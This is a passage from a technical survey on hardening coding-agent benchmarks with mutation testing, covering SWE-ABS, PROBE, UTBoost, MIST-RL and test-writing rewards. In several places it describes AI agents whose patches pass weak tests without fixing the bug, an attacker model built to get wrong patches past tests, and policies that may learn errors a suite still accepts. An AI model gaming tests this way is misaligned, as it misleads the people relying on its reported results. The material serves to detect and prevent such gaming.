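Researchers have also applied this method, previously used on company code, to the repair tasks used to grade coding agents (models that work through a repository on their own). The mutants are incorrect variants of the reference patch. A mutant might fix only some cases of the reported bug or break something nearby. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses such mutants to judge tests that models write to reproduce bugs. Its mutants include fixes that only hide a symptom and shortcuts that work only for particular inputs, like the lookup table for `late_fee`.

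The original tests in SWE-bench Verified are predictably weak at judging agents' fixes, because each project's developers wrote them to check their own fix and had no reason to consider the different ones agents would later submit.

Two projects from 2026, SWE-ABS and PROBE, generated mutants of the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified and wrote tests to kill them. They then ran the new tests on patches that agents had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Neither project generated its tests from those patches, so the results help show whether tests written to kill mutants also catch other wrong programs.

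### A gap in a Django test

One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue asks for a change in how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. Django should pass the password through an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. The reference patch contains this line:

```python
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
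```

The call to `str` turns the password into text because the function that starts the program accepts only text in environment variables. The developers' test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so it passes with or without the conversion. *SWE-ABS* reports that 25 patches from agents left out `str` and passed, but failed once the new tests included a password that was a number.

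A mutant without `str` would have revealed this gap by surviving the original test, but a coverage report would not have, since that test already runs the line. How much the fault matters is debatable, because the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords and the expectation comes from the reference patch.

### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

SWE-ABS has two stages, and by default GPT-5 does the writing and judging in both. In the first stage, which doesn't use mutants, GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests inside the repository, where it can run them. It then looks for tests that only the reference patch could pass, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.

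Next, SWE-ABS looks for relevant code that the tests don't run. It finds the relevant code by program slicing, which follows the flow of data forwards and backwards from the lines that the patch changed. In the Django task, the changed line puts the password into `subprocess_env`, so the slice includes the earlier line that gives `passwd` its value and the later line that uses `subprocess_env` to start the program. The search can continue for several steps, but stays within the function or class that the patch changed. SWE-ABS then runs the tests, lists the lines in the slice that they didn't run, and has GPT-5 write tests for those lines.

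The second stage deals with faults in lines that the tests already run:

1. GPT-5 puts a fault related to the issue into the repaired code. It must explain why the change is wrong and why the developers' tests will miss it, then run those tests and adjust the mutant until it passes. SWE-ABS makes at most two mutants per task.
2. Three model judges vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. The majority decides, and SWE-ABS discards irrelevant mutants.
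3. SWE-ABS runs the tests from the first stage on the remaining mutants.
4. If a non-equivalent mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the reference patch. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests that rejected it.

One mutant came from a task in astropy, an astronomy library. According to the issue, a file reader should ignore letter case, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the existing tests, so it passes those tests but fails on "No".

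Equivalent mutants were only a nuisance in ACH, but here they can expose tests that are too strict. How often they expose them depends on how much their code differs from the reference patch. In one example, GPT-5 described a bug but changed only a comment, as Llama often did at Meta. A mutant like this can't expose a test that is too strict, because it runs the same code as the reference patch.

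The last step depends on the judges' votes, so if they mistake a correct alternative for a faulty one, GPT-5 will write a test to reject it. The researchers checked 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the judges on 98. This is reassuring, but the judges may make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the mutants, since GPT-5 was the default for both jobs.

### What the new tests rejected

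By the end of 2025, the 30 highest-ranked agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). *SWE-ABS* defines a task as strengthened if its new tests reject at least one patch, and 251 of the 500 tasks met this definition. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place behind a new leader with 65.4%. These results include corrections to overly strict tests that the researchers found by hand on 53 tasks.

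The researchers also measured the effect of the tests after each part of the process:

| Tests included | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for missed lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus the mutation stage | 251 | 14.56 points |

According to the paper's table, the mutation stage added 53 strengthened tasks and 3.26 points to the average drop, though the paper's text gives 44 and 3.21. With 30 agents and 500 tasks, one point corresponds to 150 patches, so this stage accounts for a net 489 of the 2,184 rejections, or 22%. The first set of added tests, which a capable model wrote after reading the reference patch, accounts for 71%.

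This probably understates what mutants can do, because the mutation stage came last, after earlier tests had already caught many errors that mutant-based tests might have caught. The stage also loosened some tests, which can only reduce the number of rejections. But the experiment did not have GPT-5 spend the same extra effort writing tests without mutants, and some of the 53 tasks might have gained from any further attempt.

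SWE-ABS had a similar effect on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in four programming languages. It strengthened 97 of 150 sampled tasks (65%) and lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the 65% is not directly comparable with the 50% on SWE-bench Verified. Still, harder tasks evidently don't always have stronger tests. The method also worked with the open model GLM-4.7, which strengthened 31 of 50 tasks, the same number as GPT-5.

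### PROBE's two kinds of mutants

PROBE, the system in *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses mutants from the start. It makes some of them with 32 fixed rules, similar to mutmut's, and tries each rule ten times at random places. GPT-5-mini then reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes another ten mutants per task. It is told to make each one a plausible but slightly wrong fix that is likely to pass.

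Both kinds of mutant stay within the patched region, usually the function or functions that the reference patch changes. PROBE removes duplicates, mutants that differ only cosmetically and mutants that a model judges equivalent, then runs the original tests on the rest.

At least one mutant survived on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Model-written mutants survived on 380 tasks and rule-based ones on 50, including five where no model-written mutant survived. The 77% doesn't estimate how often the tests accept wrong patches in general, and some survivors may be equivalent mutants that the filters missed.

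Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks with surviving mutants to see what the original tests had missed. Most often, on 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. On six, they did not cover the environments in which the code might run. One of these six was the Django password task, whose test has another gap besides the numeric password. It never starts with a password already in the environment, so a mutant that fails in that situation survived.

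GPT-5-mini then compares each surviving mutant with the reference patch and writes tests that should distinguish them. PROBE keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one survivor fails it. The test must also pass on copies of the reference patch rewritten with, for example, renamed variables or rearranged statements. Finally, a model checks whether the test depends on irrelevant details of the reference patch. These checks left 1,014 tests on 211 tasks. Another 174 tasks had a surviving mutant but got no new test.

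The new tests lowered the scores of the ten highest-ranked agents with public patches by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. They rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed. Two repeat runs rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the result does not depend on one particular set of tests.

Tests based on model-written mutants rejected 317 of the 329 patches. Tests based on rule-based mutants rejected 38, but the first set had already caught 26 of these, so the rule-based mutants added only 12. The paper's text describes them as adding 3 to 6 rejections per agent, but in its table these figures are totals that include the overlap. The rule-based mutants had also found gaps in the tests of far fewer tasks.

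Another Django task shows how a mutant can lead to a test for a different mistake. The task is to change the format in which the function `escape` writes special characters. A second function, `urlize`, has to undo that format before it processes web addresses, so the reference patch changes both. The developers' test checks only `escape`, so PROBE's mutant, which has a fault in `urlize`, survived.

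The test written to kill this mutant passes text through both functions and checks the resulting address. It also rejects a patch by an agent called Trae, which had updated `escape` but not `urlize`. The agent's omission and the mutant's deliberate edit both broke behaviour that the original test did not check.

### Why the reductions differ

An earlier system, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), wrote tests for the same benchmark without using mutants. GPT-4o chose where new tests should go and wrote them from the issue, the surrounding code and the developers' tests. The researchers ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault.

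This approach can find a gap in the tests only if some agent has already submitted an incorrect patch that passes them. It can't assess a task that no agent has solved, whereas a mutant can expose a gap before any agent has tried the task.

Yu and colleagues found that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. Agents had written 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them. They also found that the benchmark's software parsed some test logs incorrectly, and correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches from pass to fail.

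| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS | PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| Starting point for new tests | Issue and existing tests | Reference patch, missed lines and mutants | Surviving mutants |
| Tasks affected | 26 with insufficient tests | 251 with a rejected patch | 211 with new tests |
| Patches rejected | 92 of 584 | 2,184 of 11,041 | 329 of about 3,850 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its 584 patches come only from the 26 tasks where UTBoost had found a problem, while the other totals include passing patches from the whole benchmark. UTBoost's results also vary with the setting. *SWE-ABS*, which shares two authors with the UTBoost paper, reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 tasks and rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost with GPT-5-mini on their ten agents, it rejected 129 patches from a much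 smaller set.

That second run is the closest available comparison of tests written with and without mutants, since both systems used the same model and evaluated the same patches. PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, with only 14 rejected by both. Mutants may explain part of PROBE's lead, but PROBE also showed its test writer the reference patch, and UTBoost did not. SWE-ABS's first set of tests suggests that seeing the reference patch can make a large difference by itself.

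SWE-ABS lowered scores about twice as much as PROBE, and the choice of agents doesn't explain the difference. The eight agents that appear in both studies lost an average of 14.6 points with the SWE-ABS tests and 7.2 points with PROBE's. Of these eight, an agent called TRAE lost the most in both studies, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro lost the least.

Several differences between the two systems could account for the gap. SWE-ABS keeps tests unrelated to any mutant, and these produced most of its rejections. PROBE requires every test to kill a survivor, and its survivors all have faults in the patched region. SWE-ABS also used a larger model. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

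Some of the difference may also come from correct patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. PROBE checks its tests on rewritten versions of the reference patch, while SWE-ABS relies more on model judgement, followed by manual corrections. A high rejection count doesn't show that a suite is better. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the suites that rejected the most wrong patches rejected 89% of them on average, but accepted only half of the correct ones.

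### What patches written earlier can show

Adding tests to a fixed collection of patches can only reduce the number that pass or leave it unchanged, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. Even a badly written test would lower scores if it rejected enough patches, so the lower scores support the new tests only to the extent that the rejected patches are wrong. Both teams examined samples by hand and concluded that the agents had made real mistakes, which in the SWE-ABS sample were mostly faulty logic and incomplete fixes.

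If those judgements are broadly right, tests written from mutants also catch errors in other programs. PROBE gives the clearest evidence, because all 329 rejections came from tests that had to kill a mutant. In training, a policy that made the same mistakes as these agents would therefore no longer earn a reward for many of them.

The agents wrote their patches before the new tests existed, so they were under no pressure to pass them. A policy trained on a hardened suite might learn to avoid the errors that no longer earn reward, or it might learn to make other errors that the suite still accepts. Re-scoring old patches can't show which would happen, because the patches stay the same when the tests change.

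Rajan found that a stronger attacker got wrong patches past the original tests on more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that any test suite written before the submissions arrive will catch only the failures its writers anticipated. Their system reads each passing patch and writes tests aimed at its likely faults. On five benchmarks, it found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts violated a requirement of the task.

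The drop from 78.8% to 62.2% therefore reflects the old errors that the SWE-ABS tests catch, plus any correct patches they wrongly reject. Measuring how well the tests resist exploitation would require new patches, either from an attacker trying to pass the hardened suite or from a policy trained on it.

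## When a generated test rejects correct code

Every test added to a suite is another that a correct program might fail. If the test contains a mistake or requires something the task didn't specify, the policy loses reward for correct code.

### Three conditions for a valid test

A generated test should meet three conditions before it joins a hardened suite:

1. It passes on the reference patch.
2. It fails on the wrong program it targets, such as a surviving mutant.
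3. It passes on every other correct solution.

A computer can check the first two conditions by running the test on the two programs. It can't fully check the third, which covers a set of programs that nobody can list. Running the test on more solutions may reveal a correct one that fails, which proves the test invalid, but it can never prove the test valid. Someone also has to decide which solutions are correct. The existing tests can't settle that because they miss some bugs, which is why new tests are needed.

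Suppose a new task asks for `late_fee` to raise a `ValueError` when the number of days isn't whole. The reference patch adds these lines:

```python
if days != int(days):
    raise ValueError("days must be a whole number")
```

A mutant leaves out the check and charges 5 for 2.5 days. A language model that sees both versions might write this test:

```python
def test_fractional_days():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as error:
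        late_fee(2.5)
    assert str(error.value) == "days must be a whole number"
```

The test passes on the reference patch and fails on the mutant, so it meets the first two conditions. But it rejects a solution whose message is "expected an integer", even though the task doesn't specify any wording. Without its last line, the test accepts this solution and still kills the mutant.

### Most generated tests failed on the reference patch

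Rajan measured how often generated tests meet the first two conditions. Rajan started with patches that an attacker model had written to pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. For 11 of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to reject the patches. The system ran each new test on the reference patch, discarded any test that failed, and asked for another. A model judge then voted three times on whether each remaining test would reject the patch it targeted.

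Of the 111 tests, 40 passed on the reference patch and 65 failed. The other six crashed or didn't run, so 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed. To find out why tests fail, Rajan examined six tests from a separate run without the reference check, all of which the judge had approved. Each contained a specific mistake. One asserted that Django's `escape` function decodes special characters, but it encodes them. Two others could not have worked because the "wrong" patch they targeted was the reference patch.

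The judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Over four runs of the experiment, it labeled a test as blocking its target 92 times. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of these labels, and 30 of those 61 were wrong.

| What execution showed | Run without the reference check | Three runs with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The test blocks its target | 5 | 26 |
| The test fails on the reference patch | 14 | 0 |
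| The test passes on both programs | 0 | 16 |
| No clear result | 5 | 26 |
| Total claims | 24 | 68 |

With the check in place, 16 of the 42 claims that execution could settle (38%) were still wrong. In all 16 cases, the test passed on both the target and the reference patch, so it blocked neither. Running the test on the target would have exposed the mistake. The check also let through tests that crashed or didn't run, which account for 18 of the 26 unclear results in the last column. Rajan recommends treating such tests as failures.

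The judge was even less reliable about whole tasks. Rajan counts a task as repaired only if the new tests block every wrong patch the attacker found for it. Eight of the 11 tasks had a patch that was actually wrong. In the run without the reference check, seven of these eight counted as repaired under the judge's verdicts, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

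In the main run with the check, execution confirmed two of the five repairs that the judge claimed. This result is hard to interpret because, due to a file mix-up, 19 of the 20 target patches given to the test writer differed from the ones Rajan had verified. The mix-up may also have raised the 61.9% failure rate, since some of the substituted patches could have been correct.

### Letting execution decide

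In a later experiment, Rajan counted a repair only if a test, when run, passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong one. Model reviewers had identified 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith, the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. The system produced a test that met both conditions for 290 of them (90%).

The 38% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because the two experiments measured different things. The 38% is the share of individual tests that passed on the reference patch, while the 90% is the share of wrong patches that ended up with a good test, however many bad ones the system threw away. Even at the earlier failure rate, five independent attempts would produce at least one test that passes on the reference patch 91% of the time. The tasks also differed. SWE-smith's tasks are made by putting a bug into working code, so the reference patch just reverses the bug.

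A pipeline can therefore work with a test writer that is usually wrong, provided it runs every test on both programs. But this doesn't check the third condition. Rajan also wrote tests for eight tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, and ran them on 437 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 31 patches. Model reviewers had already judged 12 of these to be wrong, but nobody had reviewed the other 19. Those 19 could also be wrong, or they could be correct patches that the new tests rejected by mistake.

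### Tests that only some correct solutions pass

SWE-ABS reports a manual search for overly strict tests across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 53 of the tasks, new tests depended on details of the reference patch, even after an automatic step meant to remove such tests.

One of the 53 tasks concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it displayed binary data under a strict Python setting. The reference patch converts the data to text safely and shortens the result to 42 characters, and a generated test required the output to be no longer than that. The issue contains no such limit, and the conversion function's default is 240.

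*SWE-ABS* describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. This is the share of tasks with an overly strict test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. If every task had ten correct patches and the strict tests rejected one on each of the 53 tasks, they would reject about 1% of all correct patches. If they rejected all ten on each of those tasks, the figure would be 10.6%. It could be even higher if those tasks had more correct patches than average.

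After the researchers' corrections, the new tests still rejected at least one patch on 45 of the 53 tasks, and these tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections (23%). A sizeable part of the drop in agents' scores therefore depends on people having correctly judged what the tests should reject.

That line is not always clear. The researchers kept the debatable Django test with a numeric password. In the Django task involving `escape` and `urlize`, Li and colleagues treat Trae's patch, which changed only `escape`, as wrong, but when Rajan's attacker produced a patch with the same omission, Rajan labelled it borderline.

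### What the automatic safeguards miss

As its first safeguard, SWE-ABS has GPT-5 loosen its own overly strict tests, including those that require results in a certain order when the issue doesn't. In one astropy task, a generated test required a complete error message. The revised test checks only for the relevant column names and the phrases "expected", "found" and "first column". It accepts more solutions, but would still reject a clear message without the word "found". The developers' own test for this task also requires an exact message, so a patch with different wording would fail even with the looser generated test.

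PROBE checks tests on rewritten copies of the reference patch to remove those that depend on how the code is written, such as tests that fail when a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop. But the copies behave exactly like the reference patch, even where the task doesn't specify the behavior. Every copy of `late_fee` would raise the same error message, so the overly strict test above would pass on all of them.

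PROBE relies on its final model check to remove that kind of test. Together, the two checks removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests. Li and colleagues then examined 66 of the 329 patches that the remaining tests rejected. They conclude in one place that all 66 were invalid but mention a possible exception in another. If one of those 66 rejections was a mistake, the same rate would mean about five mistakes among all 329. This is encouraging, but the sample contains only rejected patches, so it can't be used to estimate what share of correct patches the tests reject.

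SWE-ABS's other safeguard, loosening tests that fail on equivalent mutants, has the same limitation as PROBE's copies if the mutants behave exactly like the reference patch. It is more useful when the judges also count a correct program as equivalent if it differs from the reference patch in something the task doesn't specify. SWE-ABS prompts GPT-5 to revise the test so that it passes on both programs, but not to run it on a wrong one. The revised test could therefore be too loose to catch any wrong programs.

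### Trying tests on many correct patches

A better check of the third condition is to run tests on solutions that different people or models wrote independently. Such solutions can vary a great deal. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 had different code from the developers' fix and some changed a different part of the program.

Lu and colleagues collected coding agents' patches for SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for generated tests. It has 619 repair tasks in ten programming languages, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. In one task, from the database Redis, a script could write a large number in a format that another command couldn't read. One correct patch changes how the script formats numbers, and another changes a conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value could accept both, but a test that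 expects a call to a particular function might reject one of them.

A generated suite succeeds on a task if it does three things:

- It fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch.
- It accepts every correct patch in the collection.
- It rejects every incorrect one.

The best of the 12 agent configurations, which used GPT-5.6-sol, produced test suites that handled the original code and the reference patch correctly on 59.29% of tasks. Only about 16% of those suites also gave the right answer on every other patch, so the configuration succeeded on 9.21% of tasks overall.

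That standard is demanding, because a single error among more than 100 patches counts as failure. But even on average, GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted only 50.20% of correct patches. Many of these suites also failed on the reference patch, so a pipeline with a reference check would have discarded them. Even if all the accepted patches belonged to the 59.29% of tasks that met the first requirement, the average acceptance rate on those tasks would be at most $50.20 / 59.29 \approx 85\%$. The suites that met the requirement therefore failed to accept at least 15% of correct patches on average, including any runs that gave no clear result.

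These figures don't apply directly to SWE-ABS or PROBE, which have further safeguards. SWEPatchTest also counts any patch that passes the official tests as correct. If a new test rejects a patch for a real error that the official tests miss, the benchmark counts the rejection as a mistake, even though hardened suites are meant to catch such errors. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using a model and manual review to remove tasks with weak or overly specific official tests.

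When a generated test disagrees with the official tests, it can be hard to tell which is right. In one task from the web server Caddy, the server failed to start if a global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch. But it also requires an error when the setting is empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejects a correct patch. It also accepts a patch that the official tests reject, because it doesn't check the order of the addresses. The issue doesn't specify an order, so it's debatable whether that patch is wrong.

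A collection of labelled patches can also help train models to write better tests. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on examples of test writing and compared two ways of selecting them. The first selected examples whose tests worked on the reference patch, and the second selected examples whose tests were good at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. With the same amount of data, the second method raised the acceptance of correct patches from 44% to 50% and the rejection of incorrect patches from 59% to 64%, so reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other.

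### The cost in training

Gupta and Joshi's measure of the training signal, $J$, gives false rejection the same weight as false acceptance. A new test that lowers false acceptance by 10 percentage points but raises false rejection by 15 therefore makes $J$ worse. On SWEPatchTest, GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected the most incorrect patches, but their $J$ is only about 0.39. Claude Opus 5's suites rejected slightly fewer and accepted many more correct patches, for a $J$ of about 0.53. (Both figures count runs without a clear result as errors.)

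As with false acceptance, the damage can be greater when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose four of eight attempts at the `late_fee` task are correct, but only one happens to use the reference patch's error message. With a fair test, all four score +1 under GRPO. With the strict test, the attempt that matches the message scores +2.65, and the other three correct attempts score −0.38, the same as the four wrong attempts. Training then reinforces the reference patch's wording over equally good alternatives.

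The policy normally can't see the reference patch, so the effect depends on how easy the required detail is to guess. Hardly any attempts would happen to shorten their output to 42 characters, and if every attempt fails, the task provides no training signal. A conventional error message is easier to guess, and if many tasks have tests that require details like this, the policy may learn to imitate the habits of the people who wrote the reference patches.

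A policy might also reproduce a public fix it saw in earlier training. When Rajan hid the reference patch from an attacker, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches still matched it apart from trivial differences. The attacker may have memorized these fixes, but a small bug may also have only one obvious fix.

A test that requires wrong behaviour is worse than one that is merely strict, because only a wrong program can pass it. Checking tests against the reference patch prevents this as long as the patch is correct. Neither Rajan nor Lu and colleagues used their tests as rewards in reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how large these effects would be. The problem could also be hard to notice during training, since a task whose tests reject every correct solution produces the same zero rewards as a task that is too difficult for the policy.

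## Rewarding a model for tests that kill mutants

SWE-ABS and PROBE prompt a model to write tests, then run the tests and discard those that don't work. The model isn't trained on the results, so it is just as likely to make the same mistakes on the next task. But running a test on a set of mutants also produces a score, which reinforcement learning can use as a reward to train the model to write better tests. This reward can fail in the same way as a reward for programs. If a useless test can kill mutants, the model may learn to write useless tests.

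### A test writer against a mutant writer

AdverTest, a system by Chang and colleagues, sets tests and mutants against each other without training a model. It prompts a language model to act as a test writer, which writes tests for a Java method, and as a mutant writer, which makes faulty copies of the method that each change one line. AdverTest runs the tests on the mutants, then prompts the test writer with a description of each survivor and a request for a test that would kill it. The mutant writer then targets lines the tests never run and lines where earlier mutants survived. After the first tests and mutants, the two roles take five turns in total, ending with the test writer so that it can respond to the final mutants.

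One example comes from JFreeChart, a charting library. A method that arranges blocks side by side used to crash when the left block was wider than its container, because the remaining width came out negative. The developers fixed this by using `Math.max` to keep the width from going negative. The mutant writer, working from the fixed code, replaced `Math.max` with `Math.min` in one mutant and removed it in another. Both survived the first tests, so the test writer wrote a test with a left block wider than the container. That test also catches the original bug, because the mutants had in effect undone the fix.

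On 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects, AdverTest's tests caught 66.6%. HITS, another system based on language models, caught 61.4%. EvoSuite, a traditional tool that searches for tests with high coverage, caught only 44.4%, although its tests ran more of the code. Chang and colleagues then varied the feedback on a sample of 50 bugs, using a weaker model:

| What the test writer received | Bugs caught |
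|---|---|
| Descriptions of surviving mutants (the full system) | 27 |
| The same, but with mutants made by fixed rules | 23 |
| Only the fact that some mutants had survived | 20 |
| Only the lines its tests had not run | 17 |
| No feedback after the first tests | 13 |

The difference between model-written and rule-based mutants is four bugs, and the sample is too small to say much about it. But the full system caught twice as many bugs as the first tests did, so a model can use information about surviving mutants.

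### Rewarding only new kills

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, used similar information as a training reward. Their policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a series of tests for a short Python function. If the reward simply counted the mutants each test killed, the policy could earn it over and over with near-copies of one good test. In MIST-RL, a test therefore earns credit only for mutants that all the earlier tests missed. The reward for test number $t$ is

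$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the test fails on the reference solution} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but kills nothing new} \\ 0.05\,q_t + \beta\,\Delta_t & \text{if it passes and kills something new} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the weighted number of newly killed mutants, $\beta$ sets how much they count, and $q_t$ is a small score for the quality of the assertions. The penalty for a redundant test grows from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth, so the policy should put its best tests first and stop when it has no useful ones left. $R_{\text{fail}}$ is the penalty for a test that rejects correct code. The paper gives it as −1 in one place and −10 in another, so it is unclear how strongly the training discouraged such tests.

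The mutants came from fixed rules, like mutmut's. On HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, the model it started from. The trained model also wrote fewer tests, 6.1 per problem instead of 7.6. When Zhu and colleagues removed the rule that only new kills count, the kill rate fell to 65.1%. Without the redundancy penalty, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

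The improvement was much smaller when the tests were used to choose the best of ten candidate programs. The chosen program was correct on 48.8% of problems with MIST-RL's tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five problems out of 164. In this experiment, killing many more rule-based mutants made the tests only slightly better at recognising correct programs.

MIST-RL has the policy write one test at a time, whereas the later *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) has it write a whole suite at once and bases the reward on the suite's mutation score and size. It compares eight suites for each function and gives a bonus to any suite that no other suite beats. One suite beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. As in MIST-RL, the first test to kill a mutant gets all the credit, but *Ockhamareto* applies that credit to the tokens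 of that test. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 mutants out of 100, training makes the text of the first test more likely and the text of the other two less likely.

Ockhamareto's tests killed 49.9% of mutants on a benchmark of library functions, while the researchers' own version of MIST-RL killed 31.3% with nearly twice as many tests. Ockhamareto's tests also rejected 44.6% of the wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. Adding credit for individual tests raised the mutation score from 41.2% to 49.9% but lowered the share of tests that passed on the reference solution from 77.1% to 68.8%. A reward that puts most of its weight on kills can evidently produce tests that kill more mutants but are also wrong more often.

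### When a model tests its own patch

A coding agent often has to test its own work without a reference patch. This is difficult because a model that misunderstands an issue may write a wrong patch and then a test that expects the same wrong behaviour. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured this on 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for which GPT-5-mini wrote both a patch and a test. Both were wrong on 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent.

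The same study checked whether giving an agent tests written by other systems helped it repair code. All the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the reference patch, but only some helped. Those that wrongly accepted few mutants raised the agent's pass rate by 8.5 percentage points, while those that wrongly accepted more made no difference.

CoHarden, the study's own system, uses mutants while the agent works, without training the model. The agent writes a test before it tries a fix, so the fix can't influence that test. It then writes a patch and revises the test, and CoHarden makes faulty variants of the patch. With no reference available, CoHarden compares the revised test with an earlier one. If the revised test accepts more than 20% of the variants after the earlier test rejected them, CoHarden goes back to the first test and tries again. CoHarden raised GPT-5-mini's pass rate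 from 61.4% to 69.4%. But the agent still writes both the test and the patch, so some mistakes common to both can survive every round.

### A reward for patches and tests together

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to do both jobs and used hidden tests to keep its mistakes in one from being linked to its mistakes in the other. They first trained the model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, to imitate recorded attempts at 230 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then trained it on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They used the other 270 tasks for evaluation.

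In each attempt, the policy writes a patch and a test that should tell right patches from wrong ones. The training software then scores the test in four steps:

1. It makes faulty variants of the patch, about eight per attempt. Some come from fixed rules, and others from Claude Opus 4.8, which does not change during training.
2. It runs the benchmark's own tests, which the policy never sees, on every variant and on the patches from the policy's other attempts at the task.
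3. It discards the programs that these hidden tests accept. The rest form the set $S$ of known wrong programs.
4. It runs the policy's test on $S$ and records which programs fail an assertion.

The policy can see which variants survived and revise its work up to three times. The variants are strictly mutants only when the policy's patch is correct, because they are made from that patch rather than the reference patch.

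Discarding the programs that pass the hidden tests removes equivalent mutants without a judge, but it also means the policy gets no credit for finding faults that the hidden tests miss. In the Django password task, for example, a variant without `str` passes the developers' test, so it would never enter $S$. The training can make the policy's tests agree more closely with the benchmark's tests, but it doesn't directly reward the policy for writing stricter ones.

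The score for the test, called VERIF, is

$$\text{VERIF} = \frac{\text{programs killed}}{\text{programs in } S} + 0.5 \cdot [\text{all killed}] + h$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the test kills everything in $S$ and 0 otherwise. The last term, $h$, compares the test's result on the policy's own patch with that of the hidden tests. It is −0.5 for a false acceptance, −0.25 for a false rejection and 0 if the results agree. The table shows the calculation for a set of eight variants.

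| Verdict on the policy's own patch | Six killed | Eight killed |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the hidden tests | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| False rejection | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| False acceptance | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Each of the first seven kills adds 0.125 to the reward, but the eighth adds 0.625 because it also triggers the bonus. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the test killed all eight variants. A test that only checked whether the reported error had gone away would have killed at most one.

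Even a perfect score on eight variants is modest evidence. If a fixed test kills all $M$ randomly drawn variants, a formula from Mohsin and colleagues gives 95% confidence that at most $1 - 0.05^{1/M}$ of all variants would survive it. That limit is 31% for eight variants and 9% for 32.

A patch earns 3 points if it passes the hidden tests, regardless of how it does on the policy's own test. VERIF and two smaller terms for good working habits can together change the total reward by at most 2.6 points. A correct patch with a poor test therefore always earns more than a wrong patch with an excellent test, so the policy can't gain by writing a wrong patch that is easy to test.

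### Splitting the credit for a kill

A test usually contains several assertions, and some do more work than others. Mohsin and colleagues divide the credit for each killed variant equally among the assertions that detect it. MIST-RL and Ockhamareto instead give it all to the first test that does so. The difference shows up with the four tests of `late_fee` and its three killable mutants, if all the mutants have equal weight:

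| Assertion | Mutants it kills | Credit if the first takes all | Credit if shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `late_fee(0) == 0` | None | 0 | 0 |
| `late_fee(3) == 6` | `2 + days` and `max` | 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| `late_fee(20) == 30` | `2 + days` and `max` | 0 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| `late_fee(-2) == 0` | `days == 0` | 1 | 1 |

If the first test gets all the credit, the 20-day test gets none, and MIST-RL would penalise it, even though it is the only one of the four that would fail if someone removed the limit of 30. Sharing the credit gives both tests some, regardless of their order. It still discourages repetition, because an assertion that duplicates another gets only half as much credit for each kill as it would alone.

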